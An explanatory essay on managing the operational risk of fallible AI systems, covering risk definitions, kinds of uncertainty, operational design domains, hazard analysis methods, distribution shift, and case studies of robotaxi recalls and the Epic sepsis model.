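# Managing the operational risk of fallible AI in uncertain environments

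## AI error, uncertainty and operational risk

Managing the operational risk of an AI system means limiting the loss and harm caused by its errors when an organisation relies on it. Hospitals use AI to read scans, banks to screen payments, weather services to forecast storms, and taxi companies to drive cars. Most of the methods and vocabulary for managing these errors come from two older fields, bank supervision and safety engineering.

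Article 3 of the EU's AI Act lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as typical outputs of an AI system, and the OECD gives the same list. The output of an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself through other software, is often an action, such as sending an email or transferring money.

Most current AI systems learn from a finite set of examples. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes how this works for a network that classifies images. During training, an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters until it classifies as many of the training images correctly as it can. Given a new image, the network assigns a probability to each candidate answer and outputs the most probable one, which is not guaranteed to be correct. When the answer is wrong, there is no faulty line of code for an engineer to repair. Wiesbrock concludes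 that one should always expect occasional wrong answers, and that such a system is useful if it performs statistically better than the alternatives.

### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Suppose a bank uses an AI system to decide whether to approve each payment. If the system makes 10,000 decisions a day and is right 98% of the time, it makes 200 errors a day, or 73,000 a year. Whether the bank can tolerate these errors depends on which payments the system gets wrong.

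A bank's AI system that makes 200 errors in a day's 10,000 payments is 98% accurate, regardless of which payments it gets wrong. Suppose 9,900 of the payments are small card purchases and 100 are large transfers of customers' savings. If all 200 errors are purchases wrongly blocked, 200 customers try again or use another card. If 100 of the errors are on savings transfers, the bank has mishandled every large transfer that day.

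Errors also tend to come in groups. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) contrasts hardware with software. Hardware parts fail at random, at rates engineers can measure. Software failures are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause and recur until someone changes the design. Khlaaf argues that AI models share this problem and add to it. If the bank's system misjudges one payment to an unfamiliar kind of shop, it will quite likely misjudge the next thousand such payments.

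Even the 98% figure depends on the particular mix of cases as well as on the system. Wiesbrock gives the example of a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs measures an accuracy of 94%. A second tester, who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs, measures 86%, and both have counted correctly. Germany has roughly four cats for every three dogs, and on that mix the same system scores 90.7%. Accuracy can therefore fall in use because the cases change, even if the system does not. This is one form of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was built and tested on and the data it receives in use.

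### Operational risk

Banks have a precise definition of operational risk because they must hold capital against it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Calculation of RWA for operational risk* (RWA stands for risk-weighted assets) defines it as the risk of loss from "inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems or from external events". The current version of this international banking standard took effect in January 2023. Its definition includes legal risk, such as fines and private settlements, but excludes strategic and reputational risk. The payment system can lead to losses from all four sources in the definition. It may block the wrong payment, a clerk may approve a bad decision, the bank may have no procedure for complaints, or a criminal gang may change its methods.

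The banking definition of operational risk covers only losses to the bank. If the system blocks a customer's card and she cannot buy medicine, the harm to her counts only if the bank ends up paying for it. Safety engineers focus on the harm itself. In *System Safety*, Fairley, Pyster and Squires describe safety in the most general sense as freedom from harm, and Khlaaf describes it as preventing a system from harming its surroundings, whether people, nature or property. An organisation that runs AI needs to consider both loss and harm, so it is more useful to define operational risk as the risk of either one from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events.

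Khlaaf points out that a system can meet its specification and still do harm, which talk of accuracy tends to hide. Her example is a driverless car that must get into the correct lane before a turn. The car could do this but force another driver to brake hard. She therefore adds a separate safety requirement that the car must not cross a lane boundary if doing so would make a road user travelling at a legal speed accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared.

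### Risk as scenario, likelihood and consequence

"Risk" needs a tighter definition here than in ordinary speech, and the standard one comes from nuclear engineering. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, Kaplan and Garrick (1981) distinguish risk from hazard. A hazard is a source of danger, while risk includes the likelihood that the danger causes damage. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it carries great risk in a rowboat but little on a liner. They argue that safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes, but never zero.

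They then define a risk analysis as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does? Each answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Here is such a set for the payment system, with invented figures. Each row describes a possible worst event of the year, so only one row can apply to any given year.

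| Worst event of the year | Probability | Cost | Probability of a cost at least this high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly blocked payments lead to refunds and complaints | 0.90 | €20,000 | 1.00 |
| A new type of fraud gets through for a week | 0.09 | €2 million | 0.10 |
| A faulty update blocks all payments for a day | 0.01 | €30 million | 0.01 |

Plotting the last column against cost gives what Kaplan and Garrick call the risk curve. They object to the common formula "probability times consequence" because it replaces the curve with its average. The average here is €498,000 a year, which does not appear in any row and would badly mislead anyone deciding how much cash to keep in reserve. Three-fifths of that average comes from the faulty update, the event the bank is likely to know least about.

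Rulebooks often define risk more coarsely. The AI Act defines it as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, with no mention of scenarios. Under the US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, an analyst gives each hazard one severity category and one probability level, and a table converts the pair into High, Serious, Medium or Low, according to a briefing from NDIA (2014), a US defence-industry association. These labels are convenient for sorting a long list of hazards, but they lose most of the information in the curve, and the fuller form is worth the trouble for an expensive decision. Paté-Cornell (2025) still uses that form in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, describing risk by the probability distribution of outcomes and citing Kaplan and Garrick for it.

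The obvious weakness of quantitative risk analysis is that someone has to think of the scenarios. Critics of an early reactor safety study said they worried less about the accidents it listed than about those it missed. In response, Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding a category called "other" for every scenario nobody has thought of, and estimating its probability from the evidence, as they would for a listed scenario. That evidence always includes the fact that nothing in the category has happened yet, since anything that had would be listed separately. This answer is reasonable for a machine with decades of operating history, but the same evidence is much weaker for an AI system that its developer replaced last month. Garrick later wrote that incompleteness stood out above all other criticisms of quantitative risk analysis.

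### Three kinds of uncertainty

Where would the bank get the 0.01 in the bottom row? The answer depends on what sort of uncertainty it faces.

Chance variation is the scatter that remains even when one knows the odds, as with a fair die. Engineers call it aleatory uncertainty, from the Latin for dice. If the payment system's error rate is exactly 2% and its errors are independent, the daily count will still vary, falling between about 173 and 227 on 95% of days. Real errors come in groups, so the true spread is wider.

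Epistemic uncertainty, or lack of knowledge, shrinks as data come in. Suppose the bank has checked only 500 past decisions and found 10 errors. The measured error rate is 2%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 3.6%. Checking 50,000 decisions would make that range much narrower. Epistemic uncertainty and chance variation usually occur together. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* gives the example of wind on a building, where the wind varies by chance and engineers have only a limited record from which to estimate how it varies.

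The boundary between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the names suggest. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. By that test, the uncertainty in a coin toss can be either kind because, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out, someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that the distinction, as machine-learning researchers use it, is contradictory. That may well be right in theory, but it is still useful in practice to ask whether more data would help and what it would cost.

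"Epistemic" often has a narrower meaning in machine learning. According to the review *Machine Learning* (2025), it usually means uncertainty about the model's parameters after training, which a larger training set would reduce. This meaning excludes much of what a bank does not know, such as whether next year's fraud will resemble last year's.

In some situations, nobody can give a credible probability. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* calls uncertainty deep when experts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, which probabilities to use or how to value the outcomes. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, argue that general-purpose AI often creates this condition because it has so many possible uses that no one can foresee them all or say whom they will affect. They give the example of a code-writing model, which someone will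 foreseeably trick into writing malware, but they see no clear way to assign a probability to this before the model is widely used.

Kaplan and Garrick argue that probabilities can still be calculated here. For them a probability measures what one knows, while a frequency is observed in repeated trials, so thin data are precisely the reason to use probabilities. They also hold that two rational people with the same evidence must arrive at the same number. But experts on a new technology can share all their evidence and still disagree about which model of the world to use, and then the number mostly reflects the choice of model. An operator may still need to estimate a probability, but it should not approve a system because such an estimate is low. Limiting the damage is safer because it works whatever the probability is. Some of this uncertainty also fades once a system has been in wide use,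 because its record turns part of the problem into ordinary lack of knowledge.

### Complex environments and the operational design domain

The third kind of uncertainty is most common in complex environments, which are open, change over time, and have parts that react to one another. The bank's environment has all three features. New shops and ways to pay appear that nobody listed in advance, and customers' habits drift. Criminals test the system and move to whatever it lets through, so its success against one kind of fraud helps produce the next. The system also alters its own evidence, because the bank may never learn whether a payment it blocked was legitimate. More data helps less here than one would hope. i2Insights' *Managing deep uncertainty* makes the general point that complex systems keep changing and that nobody ever understands them completely.

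One response is to restrict the conditions in which the system works. Engineers of driverless cars do this with an operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which a system is meant to work. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body, mentions limits of weather, place, time of day and type of road. Under guidance from the University of York, the car should also detect when the conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, either by handing control to a human driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. If the developer cannot show that the car is safe enough within the limits, the developer may have to tighten them.

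Khlaaf proposed extending the idea from cars to AI in general. She argued that nobody can assess a general-purpose model for every conceivable task, just as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. An assessor should therefore assess one application at a time and state, among other things, who uses the system, whom it affects and through what interfaces it acts. For the payment system, the ODD might be card payments under €5,000 by existing customers, with trained fraud staff on duty. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a German specification defines ODDs for railways, and argues that all AI applications would benefit from them.

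A system can still encounter conditions outside its ODD, and a list of the conditions inside it is not enough for testing. As the cats and dogs example showed, an accuracy figure is meaningful only for a known mix of cases. Wiesbrock therefore proposes attaching a probability to each condition in the ODD, so that testers can sample cases in the proportions the system will encounter in use.

### Who does the work, and in what order

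Four parties share the operational risk of an AI system. The developer builds the system. The operator is the organisation that runs it in its own work, such as a bank. The overseer is the person who watches what the system does and can step in. The regulator is the public authority that sets or enforces the rules. Unlike the engineering literature, the AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and the operator a "deployer". It uses "operator" for everyone in the supply chain, including importers and distributors. One company can be both developer and operator, for example if it builds and runs driverless taxis.

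The parties see risk differently because they have different information. Kaplan and Garrick give the example of a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox. If asked, he would have said that reaching inside was not risky, but the people who put the snake there knew it was. A similar gap separates a developer that has watched its system fail in testing from an operator that has read only the sales material. The overseer's role, meanwhile, is vague. Khlaaf warns that companies cite a "human in the loop" as a safeguard without specifying what that person is supposed to do.

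Safety engineers have long worked through the tasks in a fixed order. A 2005 NDIA briefing on the US military standard lists the steps as planning, identifying hazards, assessing their risks, acting on them, and accepting the risk that remains. AcqNotes' *System Safety* explains that the aim is to eliminate a hazard if possible, and to reduce its risk only if not. For an AI system, the operator states the ODD, looks for ways the system can fail there, and estimates how often it will. The operator then has the system hand over doubtful cases, limits what an error can do, and gives overseers the power and time to override. Next, the operator decides whether the residual risk, the risk that remains after these safeguards, is low enough to deploy the system. This decision often rests on a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. After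 that, the operator monitors the system and returns to the first step when the system or its surroundings change.

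## Finding how the system can fail in its environment

An operator needs some idea of how a system can fail before estimating how often it will fail or guarding against those failures. The search for possible failures is mostly desk work at first. People who know the system and people who know its environment go through a description of both and look for mismatches between them. The car industry has written the most detailed procedure for this, because its older safety standard did not cover the possibility, raised by driverless cars, that a vehicle can be dangerous when nothing in it is broken.

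### Writing down the conditions

The search starts from the ODD. A useful ODD gives each condition a range that someone can check and records how to tell when the condition no longer holds. For the bank's payment system, account records show whether a payer is an existing customer, and the staff rota shows whether trained fraud staff are on duty. "Normal trading conditions" would be useless as an entry because nobody could tell when they had ended.

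Ordinary conditions can also be unusual in combination. A €4,000 payment is ordinary, and so is a payment from a new phone, but a €4,000 payment from a new phone at three in the morning is not. Wiesbrock argues that a tree-like list is too simple for an ODD of any complexity. He accepts that nobody can list every driving situation, so he asks only that the test cases cover all the essential scenarios in the original design, and someone still has to judge which scenarios those are.

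### Sorting situations into four areas

The next step comes from ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). An earlier standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults in a car's electronics and assumes that the car would be safe if everything worked as intended. ISO 21448 drops that assumption and covers cars that cannot perceive their surroundings correctly, algorithms that cope badly with varied sensor input, and decisions that people do not expect. According to the standard, these problems are particularly relevant to machine learning.

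Two terms from the standard are useful well beyond cars. A *functional insufficiency* is a weakness in what the system can do or in how its designers specified it. A *triggering condition* is the circumstance that turns the weakness into dangerous behaviour. An analyst needs to find both. For example, a camera that low sun can blind has that weakness all day, but it does no harm until the car drives west at sunset.

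ISO 21448 then sorts situations into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) lists these areas, and the table below applies them to the payment system.

| Area | Type of situation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A regular customer buys groceries at her usual shop |
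| 2 | Known, hazardous | A customer travels abroad, and the system tends to block such payments |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | Criminals start a type of scam that nobody at the bank has heard of |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | A new type of shop opens, and the system happens to judge its payments well |

The examples for areas 3 and 4 work only in hindsight, because a bank already knows about anything it can write down in advance. The aim is to reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) shows how a situation moves between areas. Its software generates layouts, such as narrow passages and blocked views, and runs an autonomous machine's navigation software through them in simulation. When the machine breaches a safety limit, the layout counts as a discovery from area 3. It belongs to area 2 once engineers have recorded it, and to area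 1 once they have fixed the problem and shown that the risk is acceptable. Finding a failure is progress, although it does not make the machine safer until engineers act on it.

Some unknown hazardous scenarios (area 3) will always remain. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) summarizes ISO 21448 as also requiring monitoring after release and evidence that the residual risk from these scenarios meets set criteria. A list of known scenarios cannot show that this risk meets the criteria.

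A failure may also be known to the developer but not to the operator, so the operator should ask for the developer's list of known failures before starting its own. An operator can be familiar with a situation without knowing how the system responds to it, which makes it easy to file the situation under area 1 by mistake.

### Six questions to ask of an output

To sort a situation, the analyst needs some idea of what a bad output would be. In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) suggest six questions to ask wherever an AI system passes information to a person. The examples again come from the payment system.

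| Property | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable response? | The system misjudges 2% of payments |
| Bias | Is there a persistent pattern in the unacceptable responses? | Most errors affect people who recently moved to the country |
| Variability | Does the same input always get the same response? | A language model accepts a customer's complaint on Monday and rejects an identical one on Tuesday |
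| Stability | Can a small change in the input change the output a lot? | The system approves €499 and blocks €501 |
| Uncertainty | How does the system treat doubtful inputs and report its own confidence? | The system treats a guess at the customer's location as a fact |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually near the edge of the ODD and just beyond it? | The system does well at €5,000 and little better than chance at €5,500 |

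Larwood and colleagues do not claim that the list is complete. They also ask whether the person receiving the output uses it as the designer intended.

The analyst then traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. Larwood and colleagues illustrate this with an invented air traffic system that recommends a new landing order when an aircraft makes an unplanned request to land. The controller might fail to understand the recommendation in time. The cause might be data from the edge of the ODD, or a landing order that keeps changing in response to tiny changes in the input. As a result, the controller might learn to ignore the system, or might follow it without understanding it. These two effects need different remedies, because training controllers to trust the system more would stop them from ignoring it but make them more likely to follow it without understanding it.

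### Failure mode analysis and STPA

Safety engineers have two established methods for organising such a search. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst starts by listing every component, then asks how each could fail and what would happen next. Many teams also score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. For the payment system, the failures would include a customer database that stops updating and a server that responds too slowly.

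FMEA covers parts that break thoroughly, but an AI system can do harm when no part has broken. The software company itemis warns that a purely fault-oriented analysis, such as a classical FMEA, misses hazards with no clear fault behind them. A vendor's page is weak evidence, but the point follows from the method. A fraud model that misjudges a new scam is working as its developers built it, so an analyst has no failed part to enter. The analyst can add "model gives a wrong answer" as a failure mode, but that entry doesn't help predict when the model will be wrong.

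System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) starts from the harm and works back through whoever or whatever is in control. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in the *STPA Handbook*, set out four steps. The analyst first names the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them, and then draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive. In the third step, the analyst takes each control action and asks how it could be unsafe. Here are the four possibilities for a driverless car's command to stop at a flooded road:

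- The car does not stop, and drives into deep water.
- The car stops in fast traffic for a shallow puddle, and another car hits it from behind.
- The car stops too late, when it is already in the water.
- The car stops, but moves off again while the road is still flooded.

In the last step, the analyst asks what could lead the controller to act this way, such as a wrong belief about the water's depth. These failures can happen even when no part is broken. The list also shows that "always stop for water" has drawbacks. Real failures fit the scheme well. For example, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the robotaxi company Waymo described cars that stopped for a school bus and then moved off too early.

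STPA has gaps too. It gives no probabilities and cannot identify which pictures of water a neural network will misread. It also covers only the controllers that the analyst thought to include. A firefighter placing traffic cones at a fire is controlling traffic, but a diagram of the car's software would leave her out. The 2021 draft of ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, had an annex on applying STPA to automated vehicles alongside adapted versions of other safety analyses. It seems right to use STPA to find the actions that could hurt someone and FMEA to check the hardware and data those actions depend on.

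### Three kinds of distribution shift

Neither method explains why a model that did well in testing does badly in use. Distribution shift is the most common explanation, and it comes in three kinds. Let *x* be everything the system can observe about a payment, and let *y* be the truth about it, fraudulent or legitimate. The probability of meeting a particular combination can be factored in two ways:

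P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

Here P(y | x) is the probability that a payment with features *x* is fraudulent, and P(x | y) is the probability that a fraudulent (or legitimate) payment has those features. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) classifies shifts by which of these factors changes.

**Changed inputs.** In *covariate shift*, P(x) changes and P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose the bank starts offering student accounts and sees many more small payments late at night. Fraud looks the same as before, but the system was trained on few payments like these, so it judges them poorly. A forecasting model has the same problem with record-breaking weather.

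**Changed frequency of outcomes.** In *label shift*, P(y) changes and P(x | y) stays the same, as with the testers who used different mixes of cats and dogs. Suppose a system flags 90% of fraudulent payments and 1% of legitimate ones. If one payment in 100 is fraudulent, 48% of its alerts are correct. If fraud falls to one payment in 1,000, the system still flags the same share of each kind of payment, but the staff who check its alerts find that only 8% are correct.

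In *concept shift*, the probability of an outcome given the inputs, P(y | x), changes. For example, criminals might start phoning a bank's customers and persuading them to make transfers themselves. The customer's phone, location and password are all genuine, so features that used to indicate a safe payment no longer do. This is the hardest kind of shift to notice. If the mix of inputs stays the same, a monitor that tracks only inputs will detect nothing, and the bank will find out when victims complain.

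Each kind of change calls for a different repair. If the inputs have changed, the bank needs more examples of the new payments. If the frequency has changed, it may only need to move the threshold at which the system raises an alert. If the relation has changed, the old examples are misleading, and the bank must collect new ones with known outcomes. The three changes often occur together, and it can take a while to work out which one is causing the problem.

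### Other ways a working model fails

Two models can test equally well and then behave differently in use. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called this *underspecification* in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They trained sets of models that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. The models in each set scored almost the same on ordinary test data, but their scores varied much more on harder tests, such as blurred photographs or eye scans from a type of camera absent from the training data. The training data had not determined how the models should handle these unfamiliar cases, so the random numbers affected the results.

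Models with the same test score can behave differently in use. D'Amour and colleagues compare this to forecasting an epidemic from its first weeks, when many combinations of infection and recovery rates fit the early growth equally well but predict very different peaks. An operator should therefore treat a retrained model as a new one, even if its test score has not changed, because the failures found in the old version may not apply to it.

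A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gives a clear example. About 34% of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, against about 1% from another, and a network could identify the hospital from the image alone with over 99.9% accuracy. A model trained on X-rays from both could therefore score well partly by identifying the hospital. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen sick patient above a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's AUC was 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but only 0.82 on X-rays from a third.

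Sensors can degrade without failing. ISO gives the examples of a sensor whose position on the car exposes it to vibration, and a windscreen whose optical properties affect the camera behind it. The sensor still sends data and reports no fault, but the data are worse than those the model learned from. itemis points out that adding a second sensor of the same type does not help, because it has the same weakness. A sensor that works on a different principle can help.

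A system's own actions can also corrupt the evidence it learns from. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) analysed this mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. In their model, police patrol each area in proportion to its recorded crime, and the crimes they discover are added to the record. If one area has slightly more crime than another, it eventually gets almost all of the patrols. The same loop can form at a bank that uses AI to detect fraud. If staff record every blocked payment as fraud, the next version of the system will learn to repeat the current version's mistakes and block even more legitimate payments of the same sort.

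Finally, a system can perceive a situation correctly and still decide badly. Better sensors and more training images would not solve this problem, which is easy to overlook because the system will pass a test of perception alone.

### The flood recall

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. Waymo told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that the car "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed" (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, 2026). The water swept the car into a creek in San Antonio (Claims Journal, 2026). Waymo recalled all 3,791 vehicles that ran the software.

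The filing supports the last mechanism, correct detection followed by a wrong decision. According to Waymo, a car with the defect "may slow but not stop" after it detects such water on a faster road, which rules out the simplest explanation, that the car never detected the flood.

It does not explain why the car went on, and Waymo left the field for the cause blank. Perhaps the software had a rule to slow down for standing water but no rule to stop. It may instead have estimated that the water was shallow, since "potentially untraversable" leaves room for doubt, in which case perception was partly to blame after all. Or the designers may have decided that stopping on a fast road was more dangerous. The defect concerns only faster roads, which fits this last explanation but does not establish it. The repair would be a new rule in the first case, a better estimate of depth in the second, and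 a different balance between the two risks in the third.

Under ISO 21448, flooded roads were already a known situation because the software could recognise them, but nobody had established that the car would respond safely. An analyst who asked only whether the car could detect floods would have put this situation in area 1.

As an interim remedy, Waymo narrowed the ODD. On the day of the accident, it began using weather-related controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. NHTSA's letter of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), noted that the final remedy was still under development and required Waymo to describe it in an amended report.

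The narrower ODD worked only if Waymo could tell in time that a flood was likely. On 20 May, a month after the interim remedy, another empty Waymo car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta. Claims Journal reported that the car reached the water before the National Weather Service had issued any flash flood alert. Waymo told the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026) that these alerts were only one of the inputs to its weather monitoring. A passenger in another Waymo taxi told the paper that the taxi first got stuck when it tried to pull over for safety in a flooded church parking lot. If her account is right, the car's fallback was unsafe in a flood, and an analysis that assumes a car is safe once it has pulled over would miss this.

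### The smoke recall

On 20 June 2026, two months after the San Antonio flood, an empty robotaxi from Amazon's Zoox drove into the scene of a fire. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the event in Las Vegas. According to Zoox's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), heavy smoke hid the scene, and nobody had yet closed it off with cones. The car entered, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker then guided it as it reversed, and the firefighters put cones across two of the three lanes. Nobody was hurt. Zoox recalled 105 vehicles and released new software on 15 July.

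Unlike the flood case, this appears to be a failure of perception. Zoox described the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" in certain situations, and NHTSA's letter, *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), calls it a failure to detect. Several mechanisms could have produced this failure. Heavy smoke may have been too rare in the training data, which would make this a case of changed inputs. The smoke may have degraded the sensors, so that the car could not detect what was behind the smoke. The software may also have relied on cones as the sign of a closed road, which would be a shortcut. The filing mentions the missing cones, but not whether the software depended on them.

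The car may also have made a bad decision. Zoox wrote that the update "enhances existing capability of detecting and responding to heavy smoke", so the software already had some ability to do both. The car also braked and tried to turn, so it had detected something by then, though perhaps only the fire engines. Some failures involve both perception and decision. In a separate recall over freeway construction zones, Waymo changed how well its cars recognised the zones and how much priority they gave them, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

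Zoox spent more than two weeks investigating the root cause, yet it too left the cause field blank. It had given more detail in an earlier recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), which said that a car moving slower than 0.5 metres per second might not detect a person lying in certain places right beside it. This does not explain the failure, but it gives a speed, a posture and a position that another company could use to test its own cars for the same problem.

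Zoox reported that this was the only event of its kind it had experienced, but it was not new to the industry. The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reported that the head of NHTSA had written to robotaxi companies that the agency had documented several cases of their cars driving into active emergency scenes. An operator that identifies hazards only from its own incidents will therefore start with an incomplete list.

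### The Epic sepsis model

In an older case from medicine, outsiders found a system's failure by testing it on their own patients. Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold hospitals a model that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals used it despite little independent evidence about its accuracy. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents.

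In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of them with sepsis, and measured an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they studied, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which only 843 involved sepsis, so it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and about seven of every eight flagged stays were false alarms. Doctors were already treating many of the patients with sepsis it caught, and only 183 of those patients had not received antibiotics in time.

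Several mechanisms probably contributed to the gap. The Michigan patients differed from those Epic had used to develop the model. Wong and colleagues also defined sepsis differently, which may explain part of the gap. The model also used doctors' orders as inputs. An order for antibiotics is an excellent predictor of sepsis because it usually means that a doctor already suspects an infection. A model that relies on this shortcut appears most accurate when doctors already suspect an infection and least need the prediction.

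Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, also at Michigan, supported that suspicion when they tested the model again in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). When they counted only predictions made before doctors had recognised the illness, the AUC fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing. COVID-19 exposed a different weakness. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong and colleagues, 2021) reports that the total number of daily alerts rose by 43% around the first local cases, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. In the model's data, patients with the new disease resembled patients with sepsis.

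Epic revised the model in 2022. The medical news site STAT reported that the new version relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more standard definition of sepsis, and that Epic now advised hospitals to train the model on their own data before using it. These changes closely match the suspected causes.

However, Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) found a benefit from Epic's original model in a randomised trial in the emergency department of a Cleveland hospital. When doctors and pharmacists received the alerts, patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0. The same model can thus predict poorly on a hospital's wards and still help in an emergency department where staff have a clear procedure for acting on its alerts. Operators should test the system in the place and workflow where they will use it, because results from elsewhere can make it look better or worse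 than it will be.

### What the search cannot find

A team that does all of this well will still miss things, because Area 3 is by definition what nobody has identified yet. A narrower and easier task is to check that an ODD is complete, meaning that tests have covered every relevant combination of its stated conditions. EASA, the EU's aviation regulator, expects developers to show this for AI in aircraft, but researchers at the German Aerospace Center found no standard method for doing so.

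Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, tried one on a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision. It has only five input variables: the height difference between the two aircraft, the vertical speed of each, the time until they are closest, and the system's previous advice. They divided each variable into intervals and counted the combinations:

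100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000

They then reduced the number of combinations to 192,000 by assuming that the other aircraft flies level and leaving out the previous advice. Next, they removed combinations that could not lead to a collision. With ten seconds left, for example, aircraft more than about 630 feet apart in height cannot get dangerously close. That left 76,416 combinations. An existing set of simulation data with 1.97 million rows covered 2,001 of them, or 2.62%.

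The figure is low partly because the data came from simulations that were not designed for coverage, and the method does list the gaps to fill. But a combination counts as covered after a single data point, which shows only that someone tested it, not that the system behaved correctly. The largest reduction also depends on the other aircraft flying level, which real aircraft do not always do. A driverless car or a bank has far more than five variables, and Stefani and colleagues present their study as a proof of concept.

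EASA also expects the data to be representative, with conditions in roughly the proportions the system will meet. In a companion paper, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, measure this with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the expected proportions P with the proportions Q in the test data:

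D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [P(x) / Q(x)]

The result is zero when the two match. In a country with four cats for every three dogs, the divergence is 0.36 for the tester from the first section who used 900 cats and 100 dogs, which is "poor" under the paper's guidance. For the tester with 100 cats and 900 dogs, it is 0.68, a "fail". These grades are not regulatory limits. The method also checks one condition at a time, so a data set could have the right shares of rain and darkness but contain no rainy nights.

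Both methods take the list of conditions as given, but a condition missing from the list is a more serious problem. *Grading the Graders* (2026), which applies the idea of an ODD to software that checks the reasoning of language models, points out that completeness is always relative to the stated ODD. To test whether the boundary is accurate, it proposes trying difficult cases just outside it to see whether the guarantee breaks there, as it should. Larwood and colleagues call validating ODDs an open research question.

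A journalist can run such a test by asking a question. After the Atlanta flood, the AJC asked Waymo how its cars would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as one from a burst water main. Waymo did not answer. Its interim remedy excluded roads partly on the basis of weather, and a burst main can flood a street on a dry day.

New places also bring new conditions. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), Waymo's cars kept meeting situations they were not prepared for as the company expanded to 15 American cities. Even a hazard that has already been identified can return in another form. Campbell (2026) reported in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* that on 18 November 2026, seven months after the flood in San Antonio, several Waymo cars could not get through flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic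 jams, this time harming the people stuck behind them.

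## Estimating the failure rate before deployment

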